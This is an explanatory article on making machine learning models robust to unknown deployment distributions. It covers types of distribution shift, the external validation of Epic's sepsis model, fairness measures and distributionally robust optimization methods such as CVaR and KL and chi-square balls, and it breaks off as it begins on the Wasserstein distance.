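# Robustness of machine learning models to unknown deployment distributions

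## What does it mean to be robust to an unknown deployment distribution?

A machine learning model learns patterns from a collection of examples, and its users then apply it to new cases. The examples come from a probability distribution called the source distribution. The new cases come from the deployment distribution, which many papers call the target distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A model is robust to an unknown deployment distribution if it still works acceptably after a shift to a distribution that its developers could neither sample from nor describe in advance.

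For example, a hospital's staff might train a model on the hospital's own records to predict which patients have a certain disease, then offer the model to any other hospital that wants it. They have no records from those hospitals, some of which may not have opened yet.

Training needs a quantity to minimize. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how bad a prediction is when a model with parameters $\theta$ receives the input $x$ (age, test results and so on) and the true label is $y$ (sick or healthy). The expected loss under a distribution $P$ is the average over all the cases $P$ can produce, $\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; X, Y)]$. Since nobody knows $P$ exactly, developers average over their $n$ training examples instead:

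$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimizes the average loss on the training examples. With enough examples and some care against overfitting, this average comes close to the expected loss under the source distribution, but it does not bound the loss under any other distribution.

An invented example, used throughout, shows why. Suppose 90% of the patients in the training data belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority group, and the developers must choose between two models.

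| | Loss on majority | Loss on minority | Average, 10% minority | Average, 50% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

ERM picks model A because its average training loss is lower (0.19 versus 0.23). If the minority share at a new hospital is $p$, model A's average loss is $0.1 + 0.9p$ and model B's is $0.2 + 0.3p$. The two losses are equal at $p = 1/6$, a threshold that can't be calculated from the training averages alone. Model A is therefore the better choice only when fewer than about 17% of patients belong to the minority.

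This is a mild case because both groups appear in the training data. Training loss doesn't constrain a model's predictions for patients unlike any in the records. If the relation between test results and disease changes, a model with zero training loss can be wrong about everyone. Theorists therefore try to bound the deployment error by the source error plus some measure of the shift, as in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) and a line of work going back to 2006. Such a bound is useful when someone can measure or limit the shift, but the shift term is unknown when the deployment distribution is wholly unknown.

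*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes distribution shift from overfitting, where the sample is too small to represent even the source distribution, and from contamination, where errors entered the data before training. Classical robust statistics deals with contamination by trying to recover the clean distribution behind the data, whereas a developer worried about distribution shift has to prepare for a change that comes after training.

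### Kinds of distribution shift

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) sorts shifts by which part of the data's distribution changes. Here $X$ is the patient's features, $Y$ is the label, and $G$ is membership of a protected group, such as one defined by sex or race.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the new hospital |
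|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | $P(G)$ | In the pure case, patients within each group | A larger share of the patients are women |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Patients are older, but at a given age and test result the risk is the same |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | The disease is more common, but sick patients look the same |
| Y\|X shift (concept shift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Often $P(X)$ | A revised treatment protocol changes how similar patients fare |

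The categories overlap more than the table shows. For example, if a test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, a positive result means a 50% chance of being sick where one person in ten has the disease, but only about 8% where one in a hundred has it. This is label shift, because the test is equally accurate on sick and healthy people in both places, yet the probability of disease given the test result also changes. Calling it label shift adds the information that $P(X \mid Y)$ stayed the same, which makes a correction possible.

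*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that reweighting and similar techniques can often correct covariate and label shift, at least partly, because part of the process that generated the data is stable. When $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes freely, the mapping the model learned is out of date and standard transfer methods can guarantee nothing. Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most real shifts combine more than one type, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a remedy for covariate shift alone or $P(Y \mid X)$ shift alone will not handle both together. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same covariate, label and concept categories for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

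*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) measures such shifts in practice by comparing three collections of intensive-care records, two American and one Swiss, with 216,536 stays in all. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements tracked over time differed significantly in every summary statistic tested. With samples this large, though, a significance test detects even trivial differences. The two American collections were much closer to each other than to the Swiss one, with only seven measurements differing by a medium or large amount, compared with 16 and 18 in the two Swiss-American comparisons.

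### A sepsis model at a new site

One well-documented failure involves a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Harris Health, Houston's public hospital system, began using it in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) then checked its alerts against 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023, using Epic's recommended alert threshold.

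The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and in 550 of those (7.6%) the patient developed sepsis within the next six hours. Ostermayer and colleagues report that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases over that window (its sensitivity). Over the whole hospital stay, 31.4% of alerts were correct and the model caught 41.5% of cases, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

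The Houston evaluation differed from the setting where Epic built the model in at least two ways. Houston's patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes, and Ostermayer and colleagues think they most likely differed from the original population in these respects. The evaluation also used a newer definition of sepsis, based on organ dysfunction, whereas Epic's developers had relied on lactic acid values. Changing the label's definition is a Y|X shift by construction, since the same patient can count as septic under one definition and not under the other. A study of one hospital system cannot determine how much each difference contributed to the model's poor performance, or rule out that the model was weak to begin with.

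A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside evaluations covering 922,754 patients and got 0.65. In one of those evaluations, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Differences in method between research teams can hardly explain a spread within a single study, so the site itself seems to affect performance a good deal.

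Not every model's performance drops this much. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of many intensive-care models, found that AUROC fell less on average at new sites than earlier work had suggested. As a reason for caution, it cites a 2019 sepsis-prediction competition in which AUROC fell only slightly at an unseen hospital, but the predictions there scored worse than making none on a metric that rewarded timely warnings.

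### Measures of fairness

An average can hide which people a model makes errors on, as it does for model A. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have proposed many ways to show this, and three recur in work on distribution shift. Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ be the favourable prediction, such as a referral for treatment.

Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive predictions across protected groups, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

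$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g') \right| \le \varepsilon$$

As Barrainkua and colleagues point out, a hospital could satisfy this requirement by referring patients from the disadvantaged group at random, and the requirement is contentious when the disease is more common in one group. Equalized odds avoids both problems by comparing people who share a true label. It requires groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of sick people predicted positive) and the same false positive rate (the share of healthy people predicted positive). It assumes that the recorded labels are unbiased.

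Forcing a model to meet either condition often lowers its accuracy, which may be unacceptable in medicine. We can instead minimize the worst-group loss, $\max_g \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid G=g]$, which is the model's average loss on the group where it does worst. The worst-group loss is 1.0 for model A and 0.5 for model B, so we would now choose B rather than A, the model chosen under ERM.

A model that is fair at the hospital where it was trained can be unfair at another, and the type of shift determines which fairness measures are affected. If only the group proportions change, all three measures stay the same, because each compares averages taken within groups. Label shift doesn't affect equalized odds, as long as the sick patients and the healthy patients in each group look the same as before. But it changes how many people in each group receive a positive prediction, so it can disrupt demographic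 parity. A covariate shift that affects one group more than another can disrupt all three measures.

### Adapting to one hospital or preparing for any

What developers can do about a shift depends on what they know of the place where the model is going. Barrainkua and colleagues call a method adaptive if it uses information about the deployment distribution. That information may be patient records from the new hospital, with or without labels, or knowledge of the group proportions there, or a causal diagram of which features will vary between sites. Under covariate shift, for instance, a developer with unlabelled records from the new hospital can weight each training patient by

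$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

so that the training data imitate the new population. The method fails when the new hospital has kinds of patients that the training data lack, since no weight can bring in a patient who is not there.

Epic took the adaptive approach with its second sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and corrected earlier faults, and no site ran an untuned version for comparison. Even after tuning, the score at which an alert would catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, on a scale of 0 to 100. In a statement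 to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the poor pooled results came largely from first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has localization built in. More than 100 organizations were still using the old sepsis model in August 2025.

Adapting a model requires local data, and a small or new site has little. In experiments by Tranchellini and colleagues, a network trained on one of the American collections and used unchanged on the Swiss patients reached an AUROC of 0.689. The same kind of network reached 0.567 when trained from scratch on 5% of the Swiss data, and 0.748 when trained on all of it. So at least while it has little data of its own, a hospital does best with a model from elsewhere, and the quality of its predictions depends on how robust that model is to the change of hospital.

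Robust methods, in the sense of Barrainkua and colleagues, are for users who know nothing about the deployment distribution and want one model that will perform acceptably wherever it is deployed. The methods fall into two families. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) specifies a set of distributions that the model might encounter and trains it for the one on which it performs worst. A smaller family specifies no such set and shapes the model directly, for example by making the loss equally sensitive to changes in the data for every protected group. Barrainkua and colleagues call these "deployment environment agnostic procedures". They are also called assumption-free methods, although they may still depend on unstated assumptions.

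### The worst case and why it needs a limit

DRO goes back to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning the problem takes this form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; X, Y)]$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set. For each candidate model, the inner maximization finds the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ that gives the highest expected loss. The outer minimization then picks the model for which this highest loss is lowest. If the DRO problem is solved exactly and the true deployment distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$, the model's expected loss in deployment is at most the problem's optimal value. This bound is not guaranteed for distributions outside $\mathcal{U}$.

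It may then seem safest to put every possible distribution into $\mathcal{U}$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show what follows. An average can never be larger than the largest value that goes into it, so no distribution gives an expected loss above the loss on the single worst case. One distribution does reach that level, namely the one that puts all its probability on the worst case, and it belongs to the set because every distribution does. Therefore

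$$\max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; X, Y)] = \max_{(x,y)} \; \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

and all information about how common anything is has dropped out of the problem.

For a classifier the result is close to useless. If any patient might turn out to be either sick or healthy, then for every prediction there is a case in which it is wrong. Count each error as a loss of 1, and every model that always commits to an answer has a worst-case loss of exactly 1, the careful ones and the absurd ones alike. Under the usual loss for predicted probabilities, the logarithmic loss, the best policy is to announce a 50% risk for every patient. (A model that may decline to answer has another way out, and some guarantees against arbitrary shift depend on it.)

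The ambiguity set therefore has to exclude some distributions. Many DRO methods include only distributions within a certain distance, called the radius, of the training data. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the training data, and DRO reduces to ERM. As the radius grows, DRO moves towards optimizing for the single worst case, as far as the chosen distance measure allows.

Choosing a point between the two requires a judgement about the world, and that judgement can decide which model gets deployed. Suppose that at any future hospital only the share of minority patients will differ from the training data. A developer who assumes this share will be at most 15% should choose model A, whose highest possible average loss is 0.235, compared with 0.245 for model B. If the developer instead assumes a limit of 20%, the figures are 0.28 for model A and 0.26 for model B, so model B is the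 better choice.

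## How does training against reweighted data work?

Setting a limit on the minority share, such as the 15% or 20% above, requires knowing which groups matter. Many DRO methods do not need this knowledge. They keep the training examples unchanged but vary how much each one counts, so the ambiguity set contains every population that a moderate reweighting can produce.

Let $P$ be the source distribution and $Q$ a candidate deployment distribution. The weight of a case, $r = dQ/dP$, is the ratio of its frequency under $Q$ to its frequency under $P$. If the minority grows from 10% to 20% of patients and nothing changes within the groups, each minority patient has a weight of 2 and each majority patient a weight of about 0.89. The expected loss under $Q$ is the weighted average $\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell]$, where $\ell$ is the loss on a case, so a developer can calculate it without any records from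 the new hospital.

The weights have to be non-negative and average 1. With no other limit, all the weight could go to the single worst case, which is the useless problem met above. An f-divergence supplies the limit by measuring how far the weights depart from 1:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(r)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The ambiguity set is the ball of all distributions $Q$ with $D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le \rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius. The choice of $f$ determines how much large weights increase the divergence. In practice, the $n$ training examples replace $P$, each with probability $1/n$ before reweighting.

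Finding the worst weights looks laborious, since there are $n$ of them and they change whenever the model changes. Duality gets round this by turning the maximization over weights into a minimization over one or two numbers. Duchi and Namkoong (2021), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from this general formula, which comes from earlier work in optimization:

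$$\max_{D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \eta} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] + \lambda\rho + \eta \right\}, \qquad f^*(s) = \max_t\,\{st - f(t)\}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty on divergence, and $\eta$ keeps the average weight at 1. Training minimizes jointly over the model's parameters, $\lambda$, and $\eta$, and the problem is convex if the loss is convex in the model's parameters.

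### The worst-off fraction of patients

The easiest case to picture puts a cap of $1/\alpha$ on every weight and no other limit. (In terms of $f$, weights up to the cap cost nothing and weights above it cost infinitely much.) The worst distribution then gives the maximum weight to the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses and zero to the rest. The resulting expected loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and its dual needs only $\eta$:

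$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big] \right\}$$

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. At the minimum, $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of patients from the rest, so patients whose loss is below $\eta$ do not affect training.

In the running example, if $\alpha = 0.2$ and all patients in a group have the same loss, the worst-off 20% are the whole minority (10% of patients) and an equal number from the majority. Model A has a CVaR of $(0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.1)/0.2 = 0.55$, and model B has a CVaR of $(0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2)/0.2 = 0.35$. Minimizing CVaR therefore selects B, whereas ERM selected A. The dual gives the same value for model A, since the best cutoff is $\eta = 0.1$ and $0.1 + (0.1 \times 0.9)/0.2 = 0.55$.

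These are also the two models' average losses at a hospital where half the patients belong to the minority, because a cap of 5 on the weights can raise the minority's share from 10% to 50%. Any $\alpha$ below 0.6 leads to model B, since the minority's share can then exceed one sixth, the threshold found earlier.

CVaR bounds the average loss of every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source, whether or not anyone has identified it as a group. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of estimating a mean from a mixture of populations. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate is the overall mean. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the estimate moves to the point that minimizes the loss of the worst-off population, even though the method receives no group labels.

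### The Kullback-Leibler ball

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, for which $f^*(s) = e^s - 1$. Putting this into the general formula and minimizing over $\eta$ leaves

$$\max_{\text{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ \lambda\rho + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big] \right\}$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so every case keeps some weight, and the weight rises smoothly with the loss instead of jumping at a cutoff. The weights are nearly equal, as in ERM, when $\lambda$ is very large, and almost all the weight goes to the cases with the highest losses when $\lambda$ is close to zero.

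Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$ for model A. A minority patient then weighs $e^{(1.0-0.1)/0.9} \approx 2.7$ times as much as a majority patient, which raises the minority from 10% to about 23% of the population. Model A's expected loss rises from 0.19 to 0.31, its worst case for a radius of about 0.073. Model B's worst case for the same radius is 0.27.

The KL ball doesn't cap the weights, so it is fragile when losses can be extremely large. If $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, the worst-case loss is also infinite, and the method can't rank models.

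### A small ball penalizes uneven losses

The chi-square divergence uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$. (Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles every radius.) For small radii the worst-case loss takes a familiar form, and the derivation is short. Write the reweighted probability of example $i$ as $1/n + u_i$. The changes $u_i$ sum to zero, and the radius limits the sum of their squares to $2\rho/n$. Let $\bar\ell$ be the mean loss and $s$ the standard deviation of the losses. Then the increase in expected loss is

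$$\sum_i u_i \ell_i = \sum_i u_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}} \cdot \sqrt{n}\,s = \sqrt{2\rho}\;s$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when each $u_i$ is proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$, which is possible as long as no probability becomes negative. So

$$\max_{D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho}\;s$$

Robust training with a small chi-square ball is thus ordinary training plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. Model A's losses have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and model B's have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Model B becomes the better choice once $\sqrt{2\rho}$ exceeds about 0.22, or equivalently once the radius $\rho$ exceeds about 0.025. The formula holds for both models up to a radius of 4.5, where the majority's weight reaches zero and only the minority's loss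 remains.

This derivation comes from Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. They shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$ because they want to protect against an unrepresentative sample from the source distribution. But a developer who expects a real shift has to keep the radius fixed however much data comes in. The DRO version is also useful in practice because it stays convex when the losses are convex, while directly minimizing the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is in general a non-convex problem.

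### Robustness can require more data

Estimating a worst case takes more data than estimating an average if the worst case depends on rare events. The 2021 paper by Duchi and Namkoong makes this precise for divergences in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$ for large $t$, with $k > 1$ and losses that stay within fixed bounds. A smaller $k$ makes very large weights cheaper and so gives more robustness at the same radius. Define $k_* = k/(k-1)$. With $n$ training examples, the worst-case loss of the trained model exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order

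$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no other training method can have a better guarantee across all source distributions.

For the chi-square divergence, $k = 2$ and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for an ordinary average, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With $k = 1.5$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$ and halving the error takes eight times as much. With $k = 1.1$, it takes about 2,000 times as much. The proof of the lower bound uses a loss that is usually zero and occasionally large. The large value dominates the worst case, but a moderate sample may hardly contain it. These rates are for the least favourable source distribution. For a fixed distribution that meets certain smoothness conditions, Duchi and Namkoong recover the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate as the sample grows.

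In one test of the method, they trained a classifier on 60,000 images of digits. Most were handwritten and a small share were typed, but the images weren't labeled as one or the other. They then measured the classifier's errors on typed digits alone.

| Typed share of training data | Error on typed digits, ERM | Error on typed digits, chi-square DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
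| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

The robust classifiers lost at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on handwritten digits. They gained accuracy on typed digits, but mostly by modest amounts. Duchi and Namkoong suspect this is because typed digits are not the worst case the method is designed for.

Because each weight applies to an example's input and label together, the ball also contains some Y|X shifts. If the records include both sick and healthy patients with a given test result, reweighting can change the proportion of patients with that result who are sick. In a simulation with 100 training points, Duchi and Namkoong gradually rotated the rule that links inputs to labels. ERM had the lowest average loss when the rule was unchanged, and the most robust method had the lowest when the rule had rotated far from its original position.

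### Groups that shrink because the model serves them badly

So far the shift has come from outside. A model can also cause one. If a speech recognizer often misunderstands people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the retrained model may serve the rest even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this loop by letting the number of users in group $k$ evolve as

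$$N_k^{(t+1)} = N_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Under these dynamics, ERM can turn a fair starting point into an unfair one. Suppose a service must pick a single number for two equally large groups, and its loss is squared error. One group wants $-1$ and the other wants $+1$. ERM picks the mean, 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If chance makes the second group slightly larger, the mean moves towards $+1$, so fewer users leave that group and more leave the first. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that when the fraction of group $k$ who stay is $e^{-R_k}$, this balance is unstable, so any disturbance grows until the service caters to one group.

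Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball at each retraining. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of users, a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ (defining the divergence without the factor of ½) guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds the worst-case loss, even without group labels. For a 10% group the radius is 81, which is larger than necessary, since a population made up entirely of that group has a divergence of only 9 from the source. If the worst-case loss also stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below $\alpha$, although Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

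In their simulation of a classifier with two groups of users, the minority's accuracy under ERM collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while under DRO it stayed around 80%. They also tested an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Paid workers rated versions of the system in 1,000 assignments, and their answers were used to simulate how the user population would change. DRO raised median satisfaction among users writing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for users writing Standard American English. The feedback loop was only simulated, since no real users joined or left the service over time.

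Not knowing the groups creates two weaknesses. Patients may have high losses because they belong to a neglected minority or because their labels are wrong, and loss alone does not distinguish the two cases. People with high losses may also differ from the groups that have historically suffered discrimination, so Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions.

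### Training at scale

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the sum of the gradients of individual examples, each multiplied by its worst-case weight. To find those weights exactly, the training program has to calculate the loss on every example before each step. This is far too slow for large data sets, which is why ordinary training uses mini-batches, small random samples of the data.

The shortcut of finding the worst-case weights within each mini-batch introduces a bias. With a batch of one example, that example always has a weight of 1, so the method is the same as ERM. Larger batches reduce the bias but don't eliminate it, because many of them lack the rare high losses. The worst-case loss averaged over batches is therefore at most the worst-case loss on the full data.

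Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) show in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that for CVaR the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, where $m$ is the batch size, so guarding against smaller subpopulations requires larger batches. For convex losses, the number of gradient calculations needed to reach a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the data set or the number of parameters. In their experiments, the bias was negligible for nearly every batch size above 10. Training on the full data took 9 to 16 times as much work as using batches of 50 to 5,000 to get within 2% of the best objective value on digits, and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also built an unbiased estimator, but its gradients were so noisy that it performed worse than plain mini-batches.

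These experiments trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed neural network. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin et al., 2025) describes further problems with training the whole network. The loss is no longer convex. Most DRO methods take plain gradient steps, whereas most successful neural network training uses Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The exponential in the KL dual can overflow when $\lambda$ is small. Early in training, a high loss may only mean that the network hasn't learned much yet, so it is premature to use the worst-case weights from the start.

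Their optimizer, ALSO, therefore learns the weights gradually alongside the network. At each step it

1. draws a mini-batch and calculates the gradient using the current weights;
2. updates the network with an Adam step;
3. multiplies up the weights of examples with high losses, pulls all weights part of the way back to their starting values, and rescales them to sum to 1.

A correction based on the previous step's gradient reduces sudden swings. The method can weight single examples or whole groups, and it can update a group's weight from the group's members in the batch. Feoktistov and colleagues prove that the method converges for smooth non-convex losses, and report that it outperformed standard training and earlier DRO methods on tasks including unbalanced classes and tabular data.

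### Inputs that never occurred in training

Better optimization does not enlarge the ambiguity set. The worst-case weights apply only to patients in the records, as do the weights that adapt a model to a known hospital. If the records include nobody over 80, training gives no protection against a hospital full of 90-year-olds, however large the set's radius.

The first row of the digits table illustrates this. When the training data contained no typed digits, DRO barely reduced the overall error on typed digits, and it raised the error on the typed digit 6 from 35.63% with ERM to 38.39%.

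### When every error counts the same

A second limit is that DRO over an f-divergence ball has no advantage over ERM under the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Classifiers are often judged by the average of this loss, their error rate. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error over any such ball.

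The argument runs as follows. Let $e$ be a classifier's error rate on the source distribution. All its errors have the same loss, so nothing is gained by giving some of them more weight than others. Replacing the weights on the errors by their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The same goes for the correct answers. We therefore need only two weights, $r_1$ for errors and $r_0$ for correct answers, and the worst-case error is the largest value of $e\,r_1$ subject to

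$$e\,r_1 + (1-e)\,r_0 = 1, \qquad e\,f(r_1) + (1-e)\,f(r_0) \le \rho$$

Nothing in this problem refers to the classifier except $e$. It makes no difference which patients the errors fall on.

We now show that a higher $e$ means a higher worst case. Let the first classifier have error rate $e$ and worst-case error $w < 1$, and let a second have a higher error rate $e'$. If $e'$ is at least $w$, the second classifier's worst case is above $w$, since reweighting can raise its error further. If $e'$ is between $e$ and $w$, we can reweight the second classifier's errors until they make up a share $w$ of the population. This requires weights of $w/e'$ on errors and $(1-w)/(1-e')$ on correct answers, both closer to 1 than the weights the first classifier needed. Their divergence is therefore below $\rho$, so we can raise the error above $w$ before the divergence reaches $\rho$. So as long as worst-case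 errors are below 1, they rank classifiers exactly as ordinary errors do. Once a classifier's worst-case error reaches 1, every classifier with a higher ordinary error also has a worst case of 1, and the criterion ranks them all equally.

For CVaR the result takes one line. As *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) points out, the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ contains as many errors as fit into it, so

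$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; e/\alpha\}$$

This reverses the ranking of the two models in the running example. Suppose the losses in the table are error rates, so model A misclassifies 10% of the majority and the entire minority, and model B misclassifies 20% of the majority and half the minority. Their overall error rates are 19% and 23%. Over the worst 20% of patients, model A's error is 95% and model B's is 100%, so model A now has the lower CVaR. Model B had the lower CVaR earlier only because every patient in a group had the same loss. With 0-1 losses, the worst 20% is filled first with misclassified patients, whichever group they belong to.

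Developers rarely train on the 0-1 loss, because it has no useful gradient. They train on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss and count errors afterwards. Hu and colleagues show that if the model is flexible enough to represent any function, DRO with the usual substitutes still leads to the predictions that are best for the source distribution. For a binary classifier with limited flexibility, they show that a solution of the DRO problem is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to large errors and hence to outliers. The resulting classifier can differ from the ERM one, which could explain the improvement on typed digits, but the theory does not guarantee that its error rate will be more robust.

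One reply is that error rates are often the wrong measure. A hospital that uses predicted risks to set priorities needs about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk to have the outcome, and the logarithmic loss reflects whether they do. With such a loss, two models can have the same average and very different worst cases, so the argument above fails. Levy and colleagues found that the benefits appeared mainly in the logarithmic loss. On digits, DRO reduced the loss of the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% with no appreciable harm to average performance, but improved that subgroup's accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, it reduced the loss on the ten worst classes by 5% to 10% and raised their accuracy by about four points, while average accuracy fell by about one point. Hashimoto and colleagues add that the worst-case loss is a valid upper bound on every group's loss even where it is loose, and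 is nearly tight when members of a group have similar losses.

Randomizing the predictions also breaks the equivalence, since a patient's expected loss can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, if ten classifiers are each wrong about a different tenth of patients, any one of them has a CVaR of 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Choosing one at random for each prediction gives every patient a 10% chance of an error, which lowers the CVaR to 0.1.

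Hu and colleagues propose adding structure to the ambiguity set. They sort the training data into categories, such as disease subtypes or places of collection, and allow only the categories' proportions to change. All patients in a category then share one weight, so the worst-case weighting can no longer increase the weight of only the misclassified patients. For a small chi-square ball, the penalty becomes the standard deviation of the error rates across categories, and model B can win again.

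Hu and colleagues tested ordinary DRO and the structured version on eight data sets, with the class labels as categories and a KL ball of radius 0.5. Without any shift, ordinary DRO had a higher error rate than ERM on all eight, and on five it was also worse when the class proportions shifted as unfavourably as the ball allowed. Under that worst-case shift, the structured version had a lower error rate than ERM on seven. On a data set of census records, for example, it cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the error without any shift rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The improvement depends on knowing which categories might change in frequency, and the user has to supply them.

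## How can an ambiguity set include data unlike the training examples?

An ambiguity set has to contain distributions that include cases absent from the training data if it is to cover, for example, a hospital with 90-year-old patients when the training records stop at age 80. The oldest DRO methods, starting with Scarf's newsvendor problem, do this with moment sets, which contain every distribution with certain summary statistics, such as a given mean and variance.

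In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can have the same moments. For example, if half of a hospital's patients are 50 and half are 70, their ages have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The same is true if 99% are about 59 and 1% are about 160. A moment set with no age limit contains both distributions, even when thousands of patient records make the second implausible. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, report that critics find the solutions from moment sets overly conservative.

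A ball around the training data avoids this problem because a developer can shrink it as far as the data justify. The ball can include distributions with new cases only if its measure of distance stays finite for those distributions.

### The cost of moving patients

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability. The work for each move is the share of probability moved times the distance it travels.

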